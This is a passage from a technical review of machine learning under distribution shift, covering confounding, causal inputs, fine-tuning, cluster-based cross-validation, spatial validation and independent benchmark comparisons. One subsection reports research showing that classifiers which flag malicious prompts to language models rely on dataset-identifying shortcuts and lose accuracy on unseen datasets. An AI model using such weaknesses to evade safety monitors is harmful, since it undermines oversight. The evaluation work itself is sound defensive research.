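I(φ;Y|E) measures how informative the features are within each environment. I(Y;E|φ) measures how much the relation between features and outcome varies across environments, and I(φ;Y|Ŷ) measures the information about the outcome that is in the features but missing from the predictions. A method that discards unstable features reduces I(Y;E|φ), but it can reduce I(φ;Y|E) by more. Blood pressure at the kidney clinics has an unstable relation to the disease, but discarding it would leave no input for predictions there.

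Reddy and colleagues go further and state that I(Y;E) and I(Y;E|φ) cancel when a hidden variable influences both X and Y and either X causes Y or Y causes X. The best strategy would then be to learn the relation in each environment, which they cite as a justification for training one expert per group. But the two terms don't always cancel. In the pooled records of the two kidney clinics, I(Y;E) is 0.029 bits and I(Y;E|X) is 0.015 bits, so blood pressure carries 0.056 bits of information about the disease, while the simplified formula gives 0.042. The decomposition itself is sound, and it is enough to show that invariance can hurt prediction more than it helps. However, learning a separate relation for each environment helps in a new one only if something observable indicates which relation applies there.

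Non-causal inputs can provide that indication. Reddy and colleagues argue that adding an input that is informative about the hidden variable, but is neither a cause nor an effect of Y, raises I(φ;Y|E) and lowers I(Y;E|φ). The telephone area code is such an input. If 80% of patients in each district have that district's area code, adding the code at the kidney clinics lowers I(Y;E|φ) from 0.015 to 0.009 bits. The table shows the average squared error at the second clinic for different ways of predicting the risk.

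| Inputs | Risks used | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | First clinic's | 0.198 |
| Blood pressure and area code | First clinic's | 0.190 |
| Blood pressure | Reweighted to the new mix | 0.183 |
| Blood pressure and area code | Reweighted to the new mix | 0.182 |
| Blood pressure and true district | First clinic's | 0.178 |
| Blood pressure and area code, but every code entered as northern | First clinic's | 0.215 |

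The area code helps even without adjustment, though less than reweighting does. Like the blood marker in the drug example, it does harm if the second clinic records it wrongly.

That risk is the main argument for relying on causes. If the data include every direct cause of Y, a prediction from these causes has the lowest worst-case squared error over all shifts that leave the process producing Y intact, however badly they disrupt the other inputs. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show how the argument weakens when a cause is missing. In their example, C₁ is a hidden cause, C₂ is an observed cause and X is a proxy:

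Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. For a model fitted before any shift, the expected squared errors are:

| Shift | Observed cause C₂ only | C₂ and proxy X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of C₁ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in C₂, variance 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The proxy becomes more useful when the hidden cause changes, and it does harm only when the proxy itself changes. In this example, that happens when the extra noise in X has a variance above 2. Using every informative input is therefore better when important causes are missing and the proxies are likely to keep working, but otherwise it is safer to leave out non-causal inputs.

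Sometimes the new inputs show which situation applies. For example, extra noise in X raises its variance, which a developer can measure without any outcomes. Zuo and Wang's method learns from many training environments how summaries of the inputs, such as variance, relate to the error when predicting with each set of inputs. It then chooses a set for each new environment. The method needs training environments in which some proxies broke, and it cannot work if a harmless and a harmful shift change the inputs in the same way. In simulations and two applications, it predicted better than any fixed set of inputs, although the gain on census income data was small.

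Even a correctly estimated causal effect can predict poorly. *Generative Invariance* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2024) points out that when the training and test distributions are the same, least squares predicts at least as well as the causal slope, because it also uses the confounding. Suppose the causal slope is 1, X has variance 1, and its covariance with the unobserved part of Y is 0.5. The best slope for prediction is then 1 + 0.5/1 = 1.5. If X has variance 4 at a new hospital and the covariance is unchanged, the best slope there is 1 + 0.5/4 = 1.125.

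Their method estimates the causal slope and the covariance separately, then uses unlabelled inputs from the new setting to update the prediction. In one illustration, they used clinical trial data from two hospitals to predict kidney function from blood pressure at a third, and the method did much better than least squares. It assumes the covariance stays the same, so it doesn't cover shifts that change the confounding.

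### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on their own task, which is called fine-tuning. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts this process to hidden confounding without a proxy, group labels or several environments. The method assumes that the distribution of the hidden variable stays fixed and only its influence on the text changes, so its aim is closer to Landeiro and Culotta's than to reweighting for a new mix.

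The method keeps an untouched copy of the language model BERT beside the one it fine-tunes. A stable component C captures what the two versions' representations of a text have in common. A local component Φ comes from the model's lowest layer, where surface cues such as particular words are easiest to detect. To classify a text, the method combines its C with the Φ of each of 20 randomly chosen texts and averages the predictions. This reduces the influence of a misleading cue in the text itself, much as averaging over both genders reduced the influence of gender.

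In one experiment, the researchers inserted the name of a website, Amazon or Yelp, into product and business reviews. In training, the name predicted the right sentiment 90% of the time. The table gives F1 scores (%) as this share falls. Weight averaging, a general technique, averages a network's parameters from several points late in training.

| Name points to the right label | Standard fine-tuning | Weight averaging | Causal fine-tuning |
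|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| 50% | 64.8 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| 10% | 37.8 | 47.4 | 49.2 |

Causal fine-tuning scored 11 points higher than standard fine-tuning under the strongest shift, but its score was still only about what random guessing would give on two equally common classes. Weight averaging, which uses no causal assumptions, achieved most of the same gain. When the misleading cues were common words such as "and" and "the", weight averaging did better, scoring 62.9 against 58.4 on Yelp reviews under the strongest shift. Causal fine-tuning did slightly better on Amazon reviews when the researchers made these cues four or eight times as strong.

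The method relies on the two copies of the model representing the misleading cue differently. When Yu and colleagues replaced the untouched copy with a second view from the fine-tuned model, the score in the website experiment fell to 37.2, no better than standard fine-tuning. The method's advantage also disappeared with enough training data.

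## How should data be split to anticipate an unknown shift?

Every method described so far has settings the developer must choose, such as the number of clusters or the strength of a penalty. Choosing them well requires data the model has not trained on. The usual procedure is cross-validation, in which the developer divides the data at random into parts called folds, trains a model on all but one, and tests it on the remaining fold. The developer repeats this until each fold has been the test set once.

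A random split gives every fold nearly the same mix of groups, so the test result can differ greatly from the model's performance on a different mix.

### Random folds and left-out groups

In an invented example, a health score is the sum of three independent parts: the effect of a stable input (variance 2), the effect of the hospital (variance 3) and noise (variance 1). The records do not name the hospital, but the patients' scans reveal it, so a model that uses the scans can learn the effect of each hospital in the training data. For a patient from a new hospital, the model applies the effect of the training hospital with the most similar scans, which is no better than choosing a training hospital at random.

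| Model uses | Squared error, random folds | Squared error, left-out hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Stable input | 4 | 4 |
| Clues to the hospital | 3 | 9 |
| Both | 1 | 7 |

Under random folds, the model that uses both the stable input and the clues to the hospital does best, and the clues even rank above the stable input. When whole hospitals are left out, the stable input alone does best. The error estimates from random folds are still correct for new patients at the known hospitals, so the right test depends on where the developer intends to use the model.

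Leave-one-cluster-out testing trains a model on all clusters but one, measures its loss on the one left out, and repeats this for each cluster in turn. A cluster can be a recorded unit, such as a hospital or a patient, or a group that an algorithm has estimated. Barnes and Dubrawski (2019), in *On the Interaction Effects Between Prediction and Clustering*, write the result for cluster c as

(1/n_c) Σ_{i in c} ℓ(yᵢ, f₋c(xᵢ))

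Here n_c is the size of the cluster and f₋c is the predictor trained without it. If the clusters are a fair sample of those the model will be used on later, this is an unbiased estimate of the loss on a new cluster, for a model trained on one cluster fewer. Many researchers don't hold out whole clusters. In a review that Barnes and Dubrawski cite, more than half of the medical studies had records of the same patient in both the training and the test data. In ecology, Roberts, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2017) warned that ignoring such structure leads researchers to seriously underestimate prediction error.

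With thousands of patients, training one model per left-out patient is slow. In *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)*, Qiu, Lake and colleagues (2024) approximate the cross-validation result from a single fit by adding a penalty to the training loss. For each parameter, an ordinary penalty squares each record's gradient and sums the squares. Theirs sums the gradients within each patient before squaring. If ten records of one patient each have a gradient of 1, they contribute 100 instead of 10. The penalty is therefore larger when the gradients of a patient's records all have the same sign. In simulations and on data about newborns in intensive care, this approximation came much closer to leave-one-cluster-out results than two standard criteria that don't account for clusters.

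### Leaving out whole datasets of prompts

Some classifiers flag malicious prompts sent to a language model. Developers usually train and test them on a pool of public datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious, and trained logistic regressions on the internal activations of four language models. After merging two closely related datasets, Fomin compared five-fold cross-validation with leaving out one whole dataset at a time.

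| Language model | AUC, random folds | AUC, left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising any of these datasets is enough to give the right label. For example, text laid out like the emails in one harmless collection is always harmless. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector gained in the same way from recognising the hospital. The datasets are also easy to recognise, since a separate classifier identified them with 96.6% accuracy. But single-class datasets explain only part of the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

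To find out what the classifiers had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. Fomin then measured how well each feature j keeps its weight in the classifier when a dataset is missing:

retention of j = min over datasets i of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

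If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one particular dataset is left out, its retention is 0.03. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 in Llama and 22 in Gemma had low retention (below 0.5). The cut-off is arbitrary, and Llama's share ranges from 14% to 56% with other choices. Six of the 14 features in Llama were also clearly more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so simply comparing the two kinds of prompt would not have exposed them.

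These features may not cause the gap. Removing all 14 lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, and accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that the signals that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that indicate malice, which would explain why none of seven standard remedies, including reweighting and class balancing, closed the gap.

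Some of the gap in AUC may come from pooling the scores of 17 classifiers, whose scales need not match. Accuracy on single datasets does not have this problem, and it also fell. On six datasets with their own test sets, it was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the whole dataset was left out of training. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of one kind of malicious prompt, so part of the drop may come from missing examples rather than a shortcut. The drop is also hard to predict. When one dataset of malicious prompts was left out, the classifier for Llama caught 98.9% of its prompts and the classifier for the smaller Qwen model caught none.

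### Spreading each cluster across all folds

Clusters can also be used to make folds similar rather than different. In *Comparing Cluster-Based Cross-Validation Strategies for Machine Learning Model Evaluation*, Spezia, Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza (2025) group similar examples within each class, then assign each cluster's members to the folds in turn. With five clusters of 20 examples and five folds, every fold gets four examples from each cluster. Leave-one-cluster-out testing would instead make each cluster a fold.

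Spreading the clusters across folds is meant to make every fold representative, so that the estimate depends less on how the data happen to be divided. Spezia and colleagues compared this method with stratified cross-validation, which only keeps the class proportions equal across folds, on 20 datasets with four learning algorithms. On the ten datasets with balanced classes, the differences in bias and in variability were not statistically significant. On the ten with imbalanced classes, stratified cross-validation with ten folds had the smallest bias in 30 of 40 comparisons.

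The researchers measured bias against the average result of 100 random splits of the same data, so their study shows how well each method predicts performance when the mix of groups stays the same. A developer needs to know this if no shift is likely. Leave-one-cluster-out testing suits a developer who expects to encounter groups that are missing from the training data.

### Choosing the most different validation set

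A developer with no recorded groups must still decide which examples to hold out for validation. Napoli and White (2024), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, propose making the validation set as different as possible from the training set. They use this validation set to choose between models with different settings, not to estimate the final model's accuracy. They measure the difference by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the two sets' average positions, using features from a network already trained on all the available data.

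The idea comes from a known bound:

validation error ≤ training error + MMD + λ

The term λ is small if some model can do well on both sets. A large MMD makes a large validation error possible but does not guarantee one, so the split is an approximate substitute for searching for the division on which a model does worst, and it takes less computation.

Finding the split with the largest MMD turns out to be a clustering problem. Let n_T and n_V be the sizes of the training and validation sets, and n their total. Let SS be the sum of squared distances between the members of a set and their average. The sum for all the data splits into a part within the two sets and a part between them, which gives

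MMD² = n/(n_T n_V) × (SS_all − SS_T − SS_V)

SS_all is the same for every split, so if the sizes are fixed, MMD is largest when SS_T + SS_V is smallest. K-means clustering with two clusters minimises that sum. Kernel k-means does the same using distances in a kernel's feature space.

Suppose four patients have readings of 0, 1, 4 and 5, which gives an SS_all of 17. Splitting them into {0, 1} and {4, 5} gives a within-set sum of squares of 1, so MMD² is 4/(2 × 2) × (17 − 1) = 16, the squared distance between the averages, 0.5 and 4.5. Splitting them into {0, 4} and {1, 5} gives a within-set sum of squares of 16, so MMD² is 1.

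If 0 and 1 are healthy patients and 4 and 5 are ill, the split with the largest MMD is useless, because the model would train on one class and face only the other in validation. Napoli and White therefore require the validation set to contain the same share h of every class (20% in their experiments). In the example, with half of each class in each set, the best permitted split has an MMD² of 1. Their algorithm starts from an initial assignment and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

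1. Compute the distance D_ij from every example i to the centre of each cluster j.
2. Reassign the examples so that the total distance is as small as possible, while the validation cluster gets the required number from each class.

The reassignment is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. With U_ij = 1 if example i goes to cluster j and 0 otherwise, it is

minimise Σ_i Σ_j U_ij D_ij

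such that U_i1 + U_i2 = 1 for every example, and Σ_{i in class g} U_i1 = h·n_g for every class g, where n_g is the size of the class. A linear programme also permits fractions, but constraints of this form always have a best solution in whole numbers, so a fast standard solver is enough. With two clusters, the solution amounts to ranking the members of each class by how much closer they are to one centre than to the other, and taking the required number from the top. The algorithm tries each cluster as the validation set and keeps the cheaper option.

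No step can increase the total, so the procedure always stops, though possibly at a local optimum. An earlier method, *ClusterDataSplit* (Wecker, Friedrich and Adel, 2020), also clusters the data while keeping class proportions similar, but assigns examples greedily. When Napoli and White ran both methods from 20 random starting points, split quality varied less with their method in all four tests, by factors from 1.8 to about 1,000.

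### What the clustered splits achieved

Napoli and White tested the method on six datasets, each with several recorded domains, such as hospitals or camera locations. They withheld one domain for testing and divided the rest into training and validation data. The table gives accuracy on the withheld domain for models chosen with different validation sets. The last row, included for reference, uses labelled data from the withheld domain.

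| Validation set | Tumours | Whale calls | Car seats | Objects | Image styles | Wild animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.0% | 76.4% | 98.1% | 70.7% | 80.3% | 38.7% | 74.7% |
| One known domain | 85.6% | 77.3% | 98.6% | 71.3% | 83.7% | 37.3% | 75.6% |
| Cluster, linear kernel | 87.2% | 78.0% | 98.4% | 76.9% | 82.7% | 43.0% | 77.7% |
| Cluster, Gaussian kernel | 87.3% | 78.3% | 98.6% | 75.2% | 82.3% | 40.1% | 77.0% |
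| Test domain | 88.3% | 85.4% | 99.1% | 77.6% | 84.4% | 45.8% | 80.1% |

The clustered splits gained 2 to 3 points over random ones. On a scale where a random split scores 0 and the test domain scores 100 for each dataset, the clustered splits scored 55 (linear) and 47 (Gaussian), while leaving out a known domain scored 28. The 95% confidence intervals for the two approaches overlap, so clustering is not clearly better than leaving out a domain when the records name one. Napoli and White also favoured combinations of dataset and training method with a large gap between the random split and the test domain, so the average gain in ordinary applications is likely to be smaller.

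Changing the split also changes the training data, which could itself affect accuracy. To check this, the researchers used data from the test domain to select every model and varied only the split that produced the training set. Accuracy was nearly the same for the random split (80.1%) and the clustered splits (80.4% and 80.2%), so the gain came from choosing better settings. Leaving out a known domain gave 76.9%, because the network saw fewer domains in training. Retraining on all domains with the chosen settings might recover this loss, but the researchers did not try it.

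The experiments only partly reproduce the situation of a developer whose groups are hidden, because they used domain labels. Training batches contained equal numbers of examples from each recorded domain, and on three datasets the split also preserved the domains' proportions. On one of these, the collection of objects, Napoli and White repeated the split without the domain labels. Accuracy with the linear kernel fell from 76.9% to 72.4%, not far above the 70.7% for a random split. Accuracy with the Gaussian kernel hardly changed (75.1%).

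Like GEORGE, the method cannot separate groups whose features look alike. It also keeps class proportions fixed, so it cannot simulate a change in disease rate. It is more constrained when there are many classes. In a test with artificial labels, the largest MMD it could reach fell from 0.221 with one class to 0.129 with 500. If no shift occurs, a random validation set is better, because settings chosen for an unusual part of the data may not be the best for the whole.

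### Clustering errors leak information

Leave-one-cluster-out testing assumes that every member of the left-out cluster is absent from the training data. Suppose a hospital matches records to patients by name and date of birth, and a misspelling causes one patient's records to be listed under two patients. Some of those records can then be in the training data while others are in the test data. A model that memorises the patient scores higher on the test, although this won't help with new patients.

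Barnes and Dubrawski analyse cases where a share p of the training data comes from the left-out cluster by mistake. They prove that the expected error on the test data never rises as p grows, if the predictor is the best of its kind for its training distribution. Under that condition, leakage can make a model look better than it is, but not worse. They also state that the first few mistakes distort the error estimate the most if the loss is smooth and strictly convex.

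The proof of that second claim uses a further condition, and the claim can fail without it. Suppose the best slope for a regression with one input is 0 in the training clusters and 1 in the left-out cluster, and 5% of the training data leaks from the left-out cluster. If the input has the same variance in both, the leak hides about 10% of the error that the wrong slope causes. It hides 57% if the variance is ten times as large in the left-out cluster. If the variance there is a tenth as large, the leak hides only 1%, and further leakage does increasing damage.

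In the experiments, the error did fall fastest at the start. Barnes and Dubrawski used four datasets with known clusters, including voice recordings grouped by patient and medical records grouped by hospital, and randomly moved test examples into the training data. This leak biased results by more than 25%. They used a linear classifier and expect more flexible models, which can memorise more, to do worse.

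They also offer a correction in which an analyst deliberately adds more leakage, records how the measured error changes, and extrapolates back to zero leakage. This requires an estimate of the original leakage rate, but a simpler test for whether leakage bias exists does not.

Groups estimated by clustering may leak much more than matched patient records. Sohoni and colleagues' best features for CelebA gave a cluster that contained at least about two thirds of the blond men. Leaving out that cluster could keep up to a third of them in the training data, and the test would then understate the error on a truly new group.

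### The dispute over maps

Ecologists disagree about whether holding out whole regions for testing estimates a model's error more fairly or exaggerates it. They often measure a quantity such as the mass of living trees at scattered sites, then train a model to predict it elsewhere from satellite and climate data. Nearby sites tend to be similar, and when sites are assigned to folds at random, most test sites have close neighbours in the training data.

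Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. With random folds, their model explained 53% of the variation in forest biomass. When they divided the sites into 44 geographical clusters and left out each in turn, it explained 14%. Its typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, close to the 82 tonnes from predicting the average everywhere. A model given only each site's coordinates did about as well as the one given satellite and climate data, so the original model had apparently learned mostly where sites were.

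*Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) objects that a map's accuracy is an average over all its points, including those near a training site. A random sample of points from the whole map gives an unbiased estimate of this average, however similar neighbouring points are. Leaving out regions tests the model only far from its training sites, so the estimated error is too high.

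To test their argument, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could compute the real error. For each way of choosing training sites, they drew 500 sites and fitted a model, and repeated this 500 times. Random folds estimated the error nearly correctly when the sites were spread across the area, but underestimated it when the sites were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated the error in every case.

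Both sides can be right, depending on how much of the map lies near training sites. Suppose the sites are clustered, and a model's average error is 10 tonnes per hectare near them and 20 far from them. Random folds then estimate an error of about 10, and testing on distant regions gives about 20. If 80% of the map is near a site, the true average error is 12, which is closer to the random-fold estimate. If only 10% is near a site, the true average is 19, which is closer to the estimate from distant regions. The African sites formed dense patches with large gaps between them, the situation in which Wadoux and colleagues themselves found random folds too optimistic. The 53% from random folds is therefore probably too high for the map as a whole, while the 14% from distant regions may be too low for areas close to the sites.

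The type of split can also change which model looks best. In *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026), the model that scored best on a standard criterion computed from the training data was the worst of three spatial models when whole regions were left out. In *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025), a study of air pollution, leaving out regions raised the errors but did not change the conclusions about which models were better.

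*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) proposes matching the folds to the model's intended use. The method measures how far each point on the map is from its nearest training site, and chooses folds so that the distances between test and training sites have a similar distribution. The folds are almost random when the sites cover the map evenly, and resemble separate regions when large areas have no sites.

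Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with four arrangements of training sites, and the matched folds gave reliable estimates in three of them. In the fourth, the model had to predict for an entirely new region, and even the matched folds and the left-out regions underestimated the error. Conditions there differed from anything in the training data, so no split of that data could reproduce them. The researchers therefore recommend making predictions and estimating accuracy only for places whose measured conditions resemble those in the training data.

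Matching also requires knowing where the model will make predictions. A mapmaker knows this in advance, but a developer who expects an unknown shift can only test the model on several plausible populations. For a diagnostic model, these might be new patients at the same hospitals, patients at a hospital left out of training, and the most unusual fifth of the patients.

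## Do these methods beat ordinary training in independent comparisons?

Most of the scores in earlier sections come from researchers who tested their own method on datasets they chose, against ordinary training they tuned themselves. Independent comparisons find smaller gains, mostly under only a few kinds of shift.

### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical data. They split each input into core features c, which indicate the label, and an attribute a, such as the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then gives

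P(y|c,a) = [P(c|y)/P(c)] × [P(a|y,c)/P(a|c)] × P(y)

They treat the first factor as stable and look for shifts in the other two. The second factor is 1 if the attribute adds no information about the label beyond what the core features provide. In the Waterbirds training set, it is far from 1. If a bird is too blurred to identify, a water background raises the probability that it is a waterbird from 23% to 85%, and a land background lowers it to 2%. In the test set, the background provides no information about the label.

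This gives four basic types of subpopulation shift. The researchers balanced the data either while training the feature layers or while training the final classifier, to find out which part of a network needs correcting under each type. The last two columns show the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training.

| Type of shift | In the training data | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
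|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The attribute predicts the label | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are much rarer than others | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attribute values never occur | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Existing algorithms improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations and class imbalance, but they did little for attribute imbalance and did not help with attributes missing from the training data.

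The next table shows worst-group accuracy when neither the training nor the validation data had group labels. Methods that need groups, such as group DRO, used the classes instead. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are collections of chest X-rays.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | MIMIC-CXR | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 66.4% | 68.6% | 59.9% |
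| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 13.7% | 57.3% | 62.2% | 52.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 65.1% | 64.9% | 60.1% |
| Classes resampled | 70.0% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO on classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.1% | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| Classifier retrained on balanced classes | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 65.4% | 68.1% | 66.1% |
| Last layer retrained on held-out data | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 67.1% | 66.2% |

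The two methods that look for hidden groups in a model's mistakes did no better than ordinary training on average. Simply balancing the classes raised the average by more than four points. Retraining the last layer, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, had the highest average, but its whole advantage came from four datasets: the first three in the table and another set of chest X-rays. On the other eight, it averaged 0.6 points lower than ordinary training. Its lead on Waterbirds probably comes partly from the held-out images, in which the minority groups are larger than in the training set.

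### Choosing a model without group labels

Yang and colleagues also compared rules for deciding when to stop training if nobody has labelled the groups. When they stopped at the highest overall validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy across six datasets averaged 15.0 points below what the best possible stopping point gave. On CheXpert the gap was 30.9 points. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class was highest reduced the average gap to 1.8 points. A developer can always use this rule because it requires only the ordinary labels.

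The rule can still miss a hidden group. If 5% of a class belongs to a group with 40% accuracy and the rest of the class has 98%, accuracy for the whole class is 95%. The rule probably works best when the group with low accuracy belongs to a class that also has low accuracy.

Across models, worst-group accuracy rose with accuracy on group-balanced data, but models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision, which the usual tables leave out. Precision is the share of cases assigned to a class that belong to it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model flags 40 of the ill and 19 of the healthy, so it correctly classifies 80% of the ill and 98% of the healthy. Another flags 45 of the ill and 95 of the healthy, so it correctly classifies 90% of each group. The second model has higher worst-group accuracy, but only 32% of the patients it flags are ill,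 compared with 68% for the first. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

### Very small minority groups

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network that already relies on a spurious feature. They used nine versions of five image datasets: artificial squares, two tasks based on CelebA, breast cancer tissue from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. Most of their training sets had only 8 images in each minority group.

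Two of the methods were group DRO and last-layer retraining. The other three start from an explanation of what the network has learned. P-ClArC estimates the direction v in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious feature, and sets every image to the same position along it:

new features = a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

Here a stands for the image's features, v has length 1, and z is the average of images without the spurious feature. RR-ClArC keeps the features but trains the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to v. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the network's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If the true class is the same, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data under its original label.

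The table averages the published worst-group accuracies. The last two columns cover the five datasets for which the researchers could estimate usable group labels.

| Method | All nine, true labels | Five, true labels | Five, estimated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.3% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Last layer retrained | 35.8% | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 48.4% | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 47.9% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
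| RR-ClArC | 60.5% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 63.4% | 64.1% | 64.1% |

CFKD did best on average, but this part of the study is not fully independent, because Bender co-invented CFKD. CFKD also had information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the spurious link. On one version of the cancer data, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers could not find out why.

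The comparison put the two older methods at a disadvantage because both had to correct a network that already fitted most of its training examples. Their low scores therefore reflect performance when minority data is almost absent and don't contradict the better results on larger datasets.

The researchers estimated the group labels with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions a network relied on. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew most of the clusters by hand, already knowing which feature they were looking for. In one CelebA task, SpRAy put 30 images in a minority group, but only 6 belonged there. In another, it sorted people by background colour instead of gender.

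Group DRO seems to lose little on average with estimated labels, but its results on individual datasets changed a lot in both directions. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6% on the cancer data and rose from 4.8% to 40.8% on a task about smiling. Worse labels should not help, so much of this variation is probably chance. Most of the validation sets had two images per minority group, so a minority group's validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

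### Predicting in new environments

Researchers have doubted whether special methods beat ordinary training since at least 2020. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight other methods on seven image datasets, including the coloured digits. The training data came from several recorded environments and the test data from a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

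Their version of ordinary training beat the best published results they collected on four standard datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. They credit a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and say the other methods might also gain from these changes. With everything else equal, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point in average accuracy.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Best method | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
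|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Much of the disagreement over invariant risk minimisation (IRM) comes from how its settings are chosen, as the last two columns show. On the coloured digits, the kind of data it was designed for, IRM beat ordinary training by nearly 12 points when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test environment. Without that data, the lead almost vanished. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

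Neither leaving out whole environments nor holding out random examples is clearly the better way to choose settings in general. Leaving out environments did worse, but most of the difference comes from the coloured digits. Without them, ordinary training averages 68.7% when environments are left out and 69.5% when random examples are held out. Napoli and White later found a small advantage for leaving out an environment, but they had favoured combinations of dataset and method where the choice of split matters.

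### Causal inputs and all inputs

People who argue for invariance often argue for predicting an outcome only from its causes. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this approach on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, benefits and politics. They sorted each task's inputs with the help of published research. "Causal" inputs almost certainly influence the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to influence them. "Arguably causal" inputs include these and any others whose influence on the outcome is plausible or runs both ways.

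For diabetes, the causal inputs were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat. High blood pressure and heart disease were effects. In all 16 tasks, models using every input predicted better than models using only the causal inputs, and models using the arguably causal inputs came in between. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved from familiar to new environments. Adding known effects to the causal inputs improved predictions in new environments. IRM and similar methods did no better than standard models restricted to the causal or arguably causal inputs.

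The strict causal lists included only 4 of 25 inputs for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital, so they surely omit some real causes. The guarantee for causal predictors requires all the direct causes. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they argue that ordinary tabular data rarely meet its conditions. In their simulations, the causal inputs predicted better only when the shift was strong. This fits Reddy and colleagues' explanation that the extra inputs act as proxies for hidden variables.

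*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that some of the "causal" inputs had an unstable relation to the outcome, and that Nastl and Hardt did not check for this before choosing them. Many non-causal inputs were stable, so it is unsurprising that using them helped. On this reading, the study shows that the assumptions failed, but not how well causal predictors perform when the assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt say something similar. A developer who cannot verify the assumptions still has good reason to start with all the inputs.

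The choice of benchmark also matters. Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, show that a benchmark can reveal reliance on spurious features only if the spurious relation reverses, or at least becomes much weaker, in the new environment. The coloured digits meet this condition, because the link between colour and label reverses in the test set. If the non-causal inputs in a table keep working in every environment, a test on that table cannot penalise a model for using them.

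### Why published rankings disagree

The largest source of disagreement is probably whether a study tuned with group labels. On CelebA, Just Train Twice reached 81.1% when its inventors tuned it with group labels, but only 48.3% when Yang and colleagues tuned it without them.

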